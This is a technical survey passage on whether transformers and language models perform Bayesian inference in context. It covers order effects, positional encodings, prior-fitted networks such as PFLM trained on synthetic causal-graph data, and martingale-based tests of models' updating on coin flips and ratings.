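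The test data came from linear regression with a normal prior on the coefficients, for which the exact predictor is known. The Exchangeable Transformer did best by a wide margin, although it had only about 0.2 million parameters, compared with 9 million for the GPT-2 networks. After training on sequences of only eight examples, it still predicted well on longer ones, where the ordinary GPT-2 did poorly. The posterior over the coefficients recovered from its simulated futures was also orders of magnitude more accurate than those from the other methods. Removing the positional encodings from GPT-2 helped as well.

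The gains depended on having enough examples in each training sequence. With one input dimension and training sequences of eight examples, the KL divergence between the exact posterior and the recovered one was 0.083. With eight dimensions and eight-example sequences, it was 6.187, and increasing the sequence length to 128 examples reduced it to 0.187.

The Exchangeable Transformer also differs from GPT-2 in size and in how it receives the examples, so it is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from ignoring order. Ye and Namkoong also describe its mask as letting each example attend only to itself and earlier ones. With 12 layers, the order of the examples could still affect its predictions.

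Mittal and colleagues later compared two masks more directly on Gaussian process data. One let all examples attend to each other, as in the original PFN, and the other was causal. The two networks did about equally well at the lengths used in training, but the causal network did about 10% better on longer sequences and needed up to 20% less training. It also needs less computation to generate a long sequence, because it can store and reuse the vectors of earlier examples. With the original mask, each new example changes those vectors, so the network has to recompute them. The computation for a sequence of length T grows as T² with the causal mask and T³ with the original one.

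These results suggest that pairing inputs with outputs and avoiding unsuitable positional encodings matter more than strict invariance to the order of examples. But both papers used small synthetic problems, and the best design for text could differ.

### How much positional encodings change the forecasts

In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, Leon Chlon and colleagues trained five small transformers on coin flips, with the bias drawn from a Beta(½, ½) prior, which favors biases near 0 and 1. The networks differed only in how they handled position. Four used standard positional encodings, and the fifth had none and averaged over its input in a way that made it permutation-invariant.

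To measure order effects, the researchers gave each network 20 flips with ten heads in 500 different orders and recorded how its forecast varied. They also measured regret, here the extra loss compared with the exact Bayesian predictor for the training prior, on sequences of 200 flips in 20 different orders each:

| Positional encoding | Variance of the forecast across orders | Average regret, bits per flip | Regret in the worst order, bits per flip |
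|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00215 | 0.00805 |
| Learned | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00170 | 0.00491 |
| Sinusoidal | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00183 | 0.00655 |
| RoPE | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00192 | 0.00549 |
| ALiBi | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00210 | 0.00982 |

Without positional encodings, the variance of the forecast across orderings of the examples is rounding error. With them it is at least 50 million times as large, but still tiny. Even for ALiBi, the standard deviation is only 0.002. The networks with positional encodings could have used order, but doing so would not have helped on their training data, and they learned to ignore it almost entirely. On average they did slightly better than the network that could not use order.

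Chlon and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a commercial language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and found a variance of 0.0102 after 20 flips and 0.0024 after 200. These correspond to standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05, so after 20 flips the order effect was about 50 times as large as in the most sensitive small network. Positional encodings make order effects possible, but they produced only slight effects in the small networks, so the size of the effect in gpt-4o-mini must owe a lot to its training or to other features of the model.

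An order effect of this size also makes it harder to tell priors apart. After seven heads in ten flips, the forecasts under the uniform prior and the mint's two-point prior differ by only 0.13. A researcher who tests only one order could easily mistake an order effect for a difference in priors.

### Bayesian on average over orders

Chlon and colleagues argue that because positional encodings break permutation invariance, we should expect a model to match a Bayesian predictor only on average over random orders, rather than in every order. They restrict this standard to data whose order carries no information, such as retrieved documents or independently drawn examples.

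The small networks with positional encodings predicted nearly as well as possible, which supports part of this claim. But the evidence for the stronger claim that such models are Bayesian on average has several weaknesses.

The table's last two columns are meant to contrast good average performance with worse performance in particular orders. The network without positional encodings shows the same contrast, so positional information can't be the cause in that network. Its worst-order regret is also higher than that of three of the four networks with positional encodings. A more likely explanation is that reordering a whole sequence changes how many heads the network has received at each point, so its small errors at particular counts add up differently. An exact predictor for coin flips would have the same total loss in every order.

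The theoretical result is also too weak to distinguish Bayesian inference from much worse forecasting methods. Under simplifying assumptions, Chlon and colleagues prove that a transformer's average total loss on n flips exceeds the unavoidable loss by at most an amount that grows like √(n log n). A forecaster could meet a bound of this kind even if it discarded all its data and started again from a uniform prior every √(n log n) flips, which is about every 33 flips in a sequence of 200. Discarding data is clearly not Bayesian inference when the coin's bias is constant. The measured regret of the small networks, about 0.4 bits over 200 flips, is much better evidence of Bayesian inference than the theorem.

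Averaging a model's forecasts over several orders of the examples makes them vary less in practice. In one experiment, gpt-4o-mini did simple classification tasks with eight examples each, shown in 20 random orders. The variance of its forecasts across orders averaged 0.018 on one kind of task and 0.037 on the other. Averaging over k random orders reduced the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√k, so 16 orders cut it to a quarter. On one of the tasks, averaging over differently worded prompts reduced the variance even more.

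Averaging forecasts over different orders of the evidence for a question also improved the predictions of two open models, by 0.15 bits per token for one and 0.014 for the other. But for any model, the log loss of the averaged forecast is never higher than the mean log loss of the separate forecasts. If two orders give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the mean loss is 0.333 bits, while the loss of the averaged forecast, 0.8, is 0.322 bits. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the averaged model is Bayesian. If the exact forecast were 0.667, the average of 0.8 would still be wrong, and averaging over more orders wouldn't remove an error that they all share.

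Averaging a model's forecasts over every possible order of the examples makes them permutation-invariant, but Mittal and colleagues' example shows that permutation-invariant forecasts don't necessarily follow from a prior. The averaged forecasts would also have to match those of a stated prior. Chlon and colleagues checked this for the small networks, whose prior they knew. Their order tests on gpt-4o-mini measure how much the forecasts vary with order, not whether the average follows from any prior.

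### Order effects in models from 2025 and 2026

Early language models could be extremely sensitive to the order of examples. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 finding that reordering the examples in a prompt could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. A 2022 study found that models' performance ranged from near chance to close to the best results of the time, depending on the order.

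In their own experiments, Li and colleagues found that order had smaller effects in newer models. They tested models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, on classification, mathematics and general knowledge. For each task they drew ten sets of examples and tried each set in ten random orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 percentage points when the order changed and 2.25 points when the examples changed. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order (2.34 points) than to the choice of examples (1.98), though some of that may be randomness in its answers.

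If the models treated the examples as exchangeable, reordering them would not affect accuracy. The orders were random, so the models probably weren't responding sensibly to a pattern in the list either. The best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than an average order on another.

Accuracy can hide order effects, because some answers become right while others become wrong. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, looked at individual answers instead. They tested 18 models that accept both text and images, in versions available in May 2026. Each question came with its answer options, documents, passages or images in six different orders, and they counted how often the answer changed at least once:

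| Model | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-VL, 27 billion parameters | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL, 0.8 billion parameters | 62% |

More capable models changed their answers less often, but none of the 18 was consistent. Some changes would happen even without reordering, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Paruchuri and colleagues repeated prompts in the same order for two Gemini models, and reordering caused substantially more changes than repetition did. They have no such control for the other models. If two options were nearly tied, a small shift in probability could change the answer, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the variances for coin flips. The study reordered evidence and answer options, not the solved examples in a few-shot prompt.

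Adding examples can make their order matter more. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same examples for two Qwen models with 14 billion parameters. With many examples, accuracy on classification tasks varied little between orders, but on reasoning tasks, where the examples included worked solutions, it varied more as the number of examples grew. The paper attributes this to the model learning from worked solutions step by step, so that each one affects what it learns from the next. If so, coin flips are a poor guide to these tasks, since the effect of order on gpt-4o-mini shrank as the sequence of flips grew longer.

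## A network trained on a chosen prior and tested on real text

Networks trained on coin flips or regression tasks have known priors, but their data look nothing like text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich came closer to text with the Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM), which they trained only on synthetic sequences and then tested on Wikipedia. They wrote its prior as a program, as for a PFN, but unlike a PFN, the PFLM trains on ordered sequences and has an architecture that is sensitive to position.

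### How the prior generates a sequence

Each training sequence comes from its own random causal graph, a set of nodes with arrows that show which nodes influence which. Every node holds a number between −1 and 1. The graph is recurrent, meaning that the values at one time step determine the values at the next. The program works like this:

1. Draw the graph. It has 8 to 32 nodes, and each node depends on two to eight others, its parents. (A node can be its own parent.)
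2. Draw an update rule for each node. The rule is one of six kinds of function of the parents' values: linear, polynomial, a sum of cosines, a small neural network, a decision tree or a step function.
3. Draw a firing rate for each node. Most nodes update at every step, but some update only every 2, 4, 8 or up to 64 steps and keep their value in between.
4. Choose starting values and run the graph forward, adding a little random noise to each update.
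5. At every step, convert the values of the first eight nodes into one byte.
6. When the sequence is long enough, discard the graph and draw a new one.

For a node i that fires at step t, the update is

hᵢ(t + 1) = clip(gᵢ(fᵢ(values of i's parents)) + noise)

Here fᵢ is the node's rule, gᵢ is a second random function such as tanh, and clip limits values to the range from −1 to 1. The slow nodes give the sequence a longer memory because they can keep the same value for many steps while influencing the output.

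In step 5, a quantizer converts the continuous values into discrete ones. It writes 1 for a node above zero and 0 for a node below. If the first node supplies the leading digit, the eight values 0.3, −0.7, 0.1, 0.9, −0.2, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.1 become 10110010, which is byte 178.

The other nodes, up to 24, never appear in the output, so a good predictor has to infer both the graph and the current values of its hidden nodes. This setup is similar to the mixture of hidden Markov models that Xie and colleagues proposed for text, with the graph as the latent concept. However, their GINC dataset had only five concepts, while PFLM's training never used the same graph twice.

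### Size and training

PFLM has 295 million parameters, and its tokens are the 256 possible bytes, so it can process any file. Fifteen of its 20 layers carry a running summary from left to right. The other five use attention over the most recent 262,144 bytes.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained it on 150 billion synthetic bytes, using log loss on the next byte. They lengthened the sequences in six stages, from 1,024 bytes to 1,048,576. The last stage used 5 billion bytes, or fewer than 5,000 full-length sequences.

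### How closely the sequences resemble text

The researchers compared 500 sequences of 4,096 bytes from the prior with 500 from each of the English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean Wikipedias. They measured four properties of each sequence: how evenly its bytes are distributed, how many different bytes it contains, how much the program gzip can compress it, and how quickly the frequency of byte pairs falls from the most common pair to the rarest. The prior's output fell within the range of the natural languages on all four. Each of four simpler random generators, including a random hidden Markov model, fell outside that range on at least one.

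The prior also reproduced how information fades with distance. In the natural languages, a byte carries about 2 bits about its neighbor and 0.1 to 0.5 bits about a byte 512 places away. The prior's median followed the same curve. When the researchers made every node fire at every step, the long-range information fell by 18%, but the four simple properties stayed the same.

These statistics don't describe PFLM's training data. The researchers measured them with the generator settings that best matched text, but trained PFLM with different settings, chosen because the resulting networks predicted natural language well. The resemblance shows what this family of priors can produce, but it doesn't establish that resembling text made the training work.

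### Predicting Wikipedia and other data

With its weights fixed, PFLM received about a million bytes from each Wikipedia and predicted every byte from the ones before. By the end of the context, its loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language, compared with a loss of 8 bits per byte for uniform guessing.

The differences between languages are hard to interpret because of how computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a Hindi, Chinese, Japanese or Korean character usually three. Every Hindi letter starts with the same byte, so a network that learns this can easily predict about a third of the bytes in Hindi text.

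Bits per byte also measure compression, which allows a comparison with ordinary compression programs. Gzip mainly exploits repeated strings, while PPMd predicts each byte from what followed the same few bytes earlier in the file. The bigram model uses only the previous byte. All of them, like PFLM, adapt to the file as they go:

| Data | PFLM | PPMd | gzip | Bigram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 4.18 | 4.90 | 6.35 | 5.32 |
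| Piano music | 2.63 | 2.99 | 3.93 | 3.59 |
| Source code | 1.54 | 1.82 | 2.40 | 3.76 |
| Proteins | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.44 | 4.21 |
| DNA | 1.94 | 2.09 | 2.25 | 1.99 |
| Molecules | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 2.36 |

PFLM has the lowest loss in every row. Its lead over PPMd is largest for speech, where exact repetition is rare, so PFLM must do more than look up earlier occurrences of the same bytes. The DNA result is less impressive, because guessing uniformly among DNA's four letters gives a loss of only 2 bits per letter.

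### Numbers and deterministic sequences

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also gave PFLM the numbers from 2 to 99,999 in order, as ordinary numerals. By the time the numbers had three digits, PFLM predicted the next one exactly when no carrying was needed. It could predict steps with a carry by four digits, and steps that carry across several nines, such as 1,299 to 1,300, by five.

In another test, PFLM picked the larger of two three-digit numbers after 8,192 solved examples in its context. On new questions, it was 97% accurate when one number was half the other, but only 68% accurate when they differed by a fifteenth. Its accuracy fell similarly, from 93% to 62%, when the task was to judge whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third. The researchers compare this pattern to the approximate number sense of young children. The similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a predictor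 that relied mostly on the first digit would also do worse on close numbers, which often start with the same digit.

The last tests used binary sequences that follow a fixed rule, where guessing costs 1 bit per symbol:

- The Rudin–Shapiro sequence depends on the binary digits of each term's position. Its loss fell to 0.04 bits after a million symbols.
- The Kolakoski sequence lists the lengths of its own runs of equal symbols. Its loss was 0.13 bits.
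- The prime indicator marks which whole numbers are prime. Its loss was 0.28 bits, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that knows only how common primes are at that size.
- The binary digits of π stayed at 1.00 bits, so PFLM learned nothing about them.

PFLM could have reached its loss of 0.28 bits on primes by learning little more than the simplest divisibility patterns. A predictor that rules out large even numbers would have a loss of about 0.30 bits, and one that also rules out multiples of three would reach 0.25.

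### What training without text isolates

PFLM shows that a network can learn to predict text from context without any text in its training data. The researchers did use natural language to choose the generator's settings, so the design contains some information about text. But those settings are a few ranges for node counts and noise levels, which can't contain a vocabulary or a grammar, so PFLM must have picked those up from the context. The selection matters more to the question of whether any sufficiently varied prior would have worked as well.

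This result has at least one close predecessor, although Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich believe they are the first to show it with a non-linguistic prior. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) trained transformers on the output of randomly initialized neural networks. He reports that the method works on real data, including natural language and code, and that its predictions improve with scale.

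None of this shows that ordinary language models acquire in-context learning the same way. PFLM also lacks the knowledge that many prompts rely on. From a list of names and nationalities, it might learn that a nationality comes next, but it could only guess that "Polish" completes "Marie Curie was" unless the context contained that fact. With a million bytes of context, which is only about 200,000 English words, it predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models, as its creators acknowledge.

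### No exact predictor to compare with

Feder and Urbanke could check how close their networks came to the exact Bayesian predictor for Markov sources. Nobody has done this for PFLM, because the exact calculation would have to average over every graph, every set of update rules and every possible history of the hidden nodes. So we don't know whether PFLM approximates Bayesian inference under its prior when it predicts Wikipedia, or uses some other general method that happens to work on both samples from the prior and Wikipedia.

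The training objective helps little here. Because of the noise, the prior gives every byte sequence some probability, so the exact prediction is defined for Wikipedia. But the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.05. If a node's value is 1 before noise is added, changing its digit requires noise of at least 20 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁹. Errors on sequences that require noise this large have practically no effect on the training loss.

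*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how large a network's extra prediction error can be on rare sources. Suppose the network's total expected log loss exceeds the exact predictor's by η bits. Its extra prediction error (the sum of squared errors in its probabilities) is then at most of order η when averaged over the prior, but it can be of order η/w on a single source with prior probability w. If η is 0.1 and w is one in a million, that is about 100,000, which would allow tens of thousands of blind guesses.

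Their proof constructs such a predictor, which copies the exact one except after one rare opening, where it guesses uniformly for a long time. Training would barely penalize this, but the predictor would do badly on a source that always begins with that opening. Wikipedia is an even harder case, since a graph of at most 32 nodes almost certainly doesn't generate it. PFLM's training objective therefore did not guarantee its success on text, which is an experimental finding.

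### A prior over random programs

A prior can include every pattern that a computer can produce, rather than being designed for text. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method, does this by giving each program a prior weight of 2^(−length in bits) and averaging the predictions of all programs consistent with the data. If some program generates the data, the method's total squared error is at most proportional to the length of the shortest such program.

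A predictor with this prior and unlimited computing power would eventually learn the digits of π, because a short program computes them. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich explain PFLM's failure by saying that nothing in the digits reveals the rule, which is true for PFLM but not for this predictor.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to approximate a limited version of Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable in full. The researchers generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, keeping at most 256 output symbols. They tested the trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings, and the transformers were only slightly more accurate than random guessing. In other experiments, where training and test sequences came from the same kind of source, transformers did well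 at the training length but failed on sequences four times as long.

Grau-Moya and colleagues note that random programs don't necessarily give high probability to the tasks people care about. A later experiment shows how much this matters. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained one network to write programs and another to predict their output. The first network earned a reward for programs whose output was in line with what the second had recently been learning. The second network's predictions of real text, images and speech improved steadily with more computation, although neither network trained on real data. (As with PFLM, the researchers used some real data to choose settings.)

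When they drew programs from a fixed random distribution instead, progress was much slower. Among 164 million such programs, they found none that produced the Fibonacci numbers, whereas the program-writing network had written one by round 512. A third prior, made of random grammars, did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. In practice, then, even a prior that includes every possible pattern has to give the useful ones enough probability for the network to encounter them in training.

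### A prior over formal languages

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started from a prior closer to language. It covers formal languages, sets of strings defined by a rule such as "one or more copies of AB", and gives simpler rules a higher probability. They transferred it to an LSTM by meta-learning:

1. Draw a formal language and train a copy of the network on some of its strings.
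2. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
3. Adjust the original network's weights so that the next copy would learn better.

This procedure produces a good starting point for further training. The network then learns a new language by changing its weights, so this is not in-context learning. On 56 new formal languages, it needed about as few examples as a Bayesian model with a similar prior, while a standard network needed roughly ten times as many.

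McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the same network without the prior, a difference of only 0.006 bits per word. The gap was much larger (51.2 against 57.4, or 0.16 bits) with a small network and one thirty-second of the data, as we would expect if a prior matters most when evidence is scarce. The prior-trained network was also better at deeply nested phrases, which resemble the repetition in the formal languages.

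Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, dispute that this training transfers a prior at all. They argue that it only gives the network favorable starting weights. When they trained the network on each formal language for longer than the original 6 to 15 passes, it began to overfit, which a Bayesian learner should resist. They also tested it on strings of n A's followed by n B's. After 1,000 training strings, it had a perfect score on the 25 most common strings but failed to predict where the string should end once n exceeded 38. The Bayesian model had learned the rule for every n. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) adds that such training may give a network a prior other than the intended one.

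The objection about starting weights doesn't apply to PFLM, whose training directly rewards the predictions a Bayesian would make from the context. The problem with scoring only common strings is more relevant, because an average over a million bytes of Wikipedia can also hide failures on rare patterns.

Training on a synthetic prior first can also help larger models that later train on text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata (2026)* did this with networks of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, using data from grids of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbors. Starting with these data lowered the later perplexity on text by up to 6% and worked better than starting with ordinary web text. The best grids for code followed simpler rules than the best ones for mathematics and web text, so here too the most useful prior depended on the later training data.

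## Tests of Bayesian updating in language models

Nobody has written down a language model's prior, so nobody can compute its exact Bayesian predictor. In 2024, Falck and colleagues used two other methods to test whether language models update like Bayesians. They checked a property that Bayesian forecasts must have for a certain kind of data, whatever the prior. They also used data so simple that most priors soon lead to nearly the same forecast.

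### Sampling continuations

Falck and colleagues tested the hypothesis that in-context learning from exchangeable data is Bayesian. They relied mainly on the martingale property, by which the forecast for the next item equals the forecast for any later one. They generated three kinds of data:

- coin flips, written as 1s and 0s, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for a 1
- numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1
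- patient records in words, for an invented disease that affects 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without

Each prompt stated that the examples were independent and identically distributed, then listed the observed examples for the model to continue. For coins and numbers, the researchers used 20, 50 or 100 observed examples and sampled 200 continuations per setting, each either half or twice as long as the observed data. They shuffled the observed examples before each continuation, so the results average over many orders.

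They computed three statistics from these continuations. One of them, the drift statistic, is the mean of the first half of a continuation minus the mean of the second half, averaged over all continuations. If 1s make up 30% of the first halves and 36% of the second halves, the drift is −0.06. Under the martingale property, the expected drift is zero. With 200 continuations of 100 flips each and a bias near 0.3, an exact predictor's drift would fall within about 0.013 of zero 95% of the time.

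The association statistic compares how closely an item is related to the next item and to a later one. For items z₁, z₂, and so on, it is the average of

(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) zᵢ

For example, a source that produces equal numbers of 0s and 1s but switches between them 60% of the time has no drift. But after a 1, the next symbol is a 1 in 40% of cases, and the symbol after that is a 1 in 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of cases. With k = 2, the association statistic is therefore 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.52) = −0.06 instead of zero.

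The spread statistic measures uncertainty about the latent task. For coins, Falck and colleagues computed the share of 1s in each continuation and took the range containing the middle half of these shares. For an exact Bayesian predictor, this range roughly halves when the observed data and the continuations both become four times as long.

The researchers compared the language models with a reference Bayesian model that had a uniform prior over the coin's bias, or a very broad prior over the mean of the numbers. They also sampled continuations from this model 300 times. A language model failed a martingale check if its drift or association statistic fell outside the range that covered 95% of the reference results. The choice of prior hardly affected this range. With 50 observed flips, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favors 0s changed the range by only about 0.0001.

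Long continuations are a harsh test because the model may slip into another kind of text. With a 1% chance of this at each step, it would happen in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues therefore gave more weight to short continuations and removed outliers.

### Which models passed

The models were GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. All date from 2023 or earlier, several generations ago, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

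| Data | Continuation | Result of the martingale checks |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Half as long as the observed data | Most models passed; GPT-4 failed for biases of 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coin flips | Twice as long | Failures became more frequent |
| Numbers with a mean of −1 | Half as long | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Patient records | Half as long | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models shown, both deviated |

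The smaller GPT-3 model, with 2.7 billion parameters, did badly even on short coin continuations, as expected, since it was already known to be poor at in-context learning. The researchers ran continuations ten times as long as the data only on models outside the GPT family. In these, the share of 1s kept rising because the models updated on their own output, which made further 1s more likely.

GPT-3.5 passed the martingale checks on numbers with a mean of −1, but the numbers it generated had a variance of 0.711, which is too low for a Bayesian who knows that the data have a variance of 1. Whatever the prior over the mean, uncertainty about the mean would raise the forecast variance above 1.

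The spread statistic also showed deviations from Bayesian updating on fair coins. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as the number of flips grew, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few flips. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is false. If it means exact Bayesian inference for exchangeable data, their results refute it for these models. The evidence against approximate Bayesian inference is more mixed, because most models passed the tests on short continuations of coin flips. Numbers are also harder to predict than coin flips for a reason unrelated to Bayes' rule, since each number takes several tokens and the model has to learn how those tokens depend on each other.

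### Running the check on engineered learners

It would help to know whether a network trained for Bayesian prediction passes the same checks. In the *Position* paper's small PFN experiment, described earlier, the forecasts narrowed over the first few steps. The average change over 100 datasets was small compared with the average standard deviation of 0.21.

A small change over the first few steps can't distinguish an engineered Bayesian learner from an implicit one, whether or not it violates the martingale property. A better control would compute the drift and association statistics for a PFN, because the martingale property requires those to be zero on average.

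Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of coin flips, with an average length of 75 and each sequence's bias drawn from a uniform prior. This is essentially PFN training applied to a language model, with much less data than a PFN normally gets. The fine-tuned model did better on the martingale checks but still didn't always pass. So a model can fail even after training that directly rewards Bayesian prediction on exchangeable data. The cause could be too little fine-tuning or behavior left over from pretraining.

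### Short memories for coin flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) read probabilities directly from small open models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, instead of sampling continuations. They rescaled the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to sum to one.

When the prompt contained no flips, every model favored heads on average across 50 wordings, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Telling the models what percentage of flips land on heads had little effect. Models without instruction tuning (post-training to follow instructions) mostly kept their predictions between 60% and 80% heads, whatever the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned versions matched it somewhat better, mainly when it was 0% or 100%.

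Actual flips had a much stronger effect. Just three flips improved the forecasts considerably, though some error remained after 100. In a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest mostly had higher errors than the smaller ones.

To study the updates themselves, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They compared the models with a forecaster that keeps a count α for heads and a count β for tails. At each flip, it multiplies both counts by a discount factor γ and adds 1 to the side that came up:

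α ← γα + 1 if heads, otherwise γα
β ← γβ + 1 if tails, otherwise γβ
forecast of heads = α / (α + β)

With γ = 1, this is exact Bayesian inference for a coin with a constant bias. With a smaller γ, older flips gradually lose influence. Gupta and colleagues fitted γ to each model, and all the values were below 1. They conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates, with a slight discounting of older flips, and that most of the error comes from poor priors.

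The fitted values suggest that the discount is often far from slight. The last two columns below show what the formula gives for seven heads in ten flips, starting from a uniform prior (α = β = 1):

| Model | Fitted γ | Forecast if the heads came last | Forecast if the heads came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes, constant bias | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.881 | 0.792 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.466 | 0.995 | 0.101 |
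| Gemma 2 2B | 0.491 | 0.994 | 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.309 | 1.000 | 0.029 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.690 | 0.942 | 0.315 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.911 | 0.761 | 0.587 |

In a long sequence, the latest flip has a weight of 1 − γ in the forecast. For both Gemma models and the instruction-tuned Llama, this weight is more than half. Some discounting is reasonable because the coin did change, but a single change in 100 flips can't justify a memory of about two flips.

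*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion to Gupta and colleagues, attributing most of the error to a misspecified model of the data rather than to faulty updating. These two explanations are hard to separate for a discount factor, because the same forecasts could come from a forecaster who forgets old flips or from one who updates correctly but expects the coin's bias to change very often.

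Discounting also exposes a weakness in the martingale checks. The earlier forecaster that moves halfway toward each new result has the martingale property, and so does a discounting forecaster with any γ. If p is the current forecast and S = α + β, so that α = pS, the average forecast after one more simulated flip is

p × (γα + 1)/(γS + 1) + (1 − p) × γα/(γS + 1) = (γpS + p)/(γS + 1) = p

A forecaster who remembers only the last two flips would therefore pass the drift and association checks. The spread statistic could detect it, because a forecaster who forgets old data stops becoming more certain as data accumulate. The spread shrinks slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which is consistent with forgetting, though other faults could also cause it.

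### Evidence that arrives over a conversation

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the coin task, a user reported one flip per turn and the model acknowledged it. At intervals, the researchers asked the model to predict the next flip by choosing between two letters, and recorded the probability it gave each letter. They asked each question twice, with the letters swapped, to cancel any preference for one letter.

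One test compared the models' forecasts with those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior, over 100 flips of coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The models' forecasts generally moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently moved too far toward 0 or 1. Putting all the flips in a single prompt visibly changed the smaller models' forecasts, so part of their error came from the conversational format. Calibration problems remained even though the single prompt also gave the total numbers of heads and tails, so poor counting can't be the whole explanation.

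A second task separates inferring a latent task from using it. The researchers fitted four types of user to real movie ratings and described each type to the model by its average rating for every movie. The model then received 50 ratings from a new user, with the movie titles removed, and had to identify the user's type and predict the user's rating of another movie. The table gives the distance from the Bayesian answer, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is no overlap:

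| Model | Error on the user's type | Error on the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Within the Qwen family, each larger model was better at identifying the type and worse at predicting the rating. The comparison with the Bayesian reference is somewhat unfair, because the reference used the full distribution of ratings for each type and the models received only averages. But models of all sizes had this disadvantage, so it doesn't explain why the larger ones predicted ratings less accurately.

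The rating task also allows a check that doesn't depend on any particular prior. For a coherent forecaster, the direct forecast of a rating y must equal the average of the forecasts for each type z, weighted by the probability of that type:

p(y | data) = Σ_z p(z | data) p(y | z, data)

Samanta and colleagues asked models for all three quantities. For several models, telling the model which type it had rated most probable improved its prediction, and the weighted average over all types gave largely the same results. A coherent forecaster's direct forecast would already equal this average, so using the average could not improve it. The improvement is therefore evidence of incoherence, and an unusual prior over ratings can't explain it. But this evidence comes from comparing answers to different prompts, and naming a type could affect a model in other ways.

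In two further tasks, the models judged social conflicts and the urgency of medical symptoms. These tasks have no exact Bayesian answer, but the underlying facts should determine the judgment. The models were less likely to find a simulated user at fault in a conflict when they talked with that user than when they only read the same facts. In the medical task, they often moved intermediate cases toward the extremes. Depending on the model, they misjudged 54% to 95% of the cases labeled "urgent", often calling them emergencies.

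### Multiple-choice questions and stated probabilities

*From Drift to Coherence* applied the martingale check to multiple-choice questions. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answered the same question repeatedly in one context. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The paper suggests that the model has a coherent belief but needs a warm-up period to reach it.

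This is hard to accept given Llama's accuracy on a benchmark of common-sense questions, which was 78.0% when it was asked once but only 50.0% when its answer came from a long series of repetitions. Putting five independently sampled answers at the start of the series reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78.0%. The probabilities a model settles on therefore depend on how the series begins, and they can give less accurate answers than asking once. The paper acknowledges that settling is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

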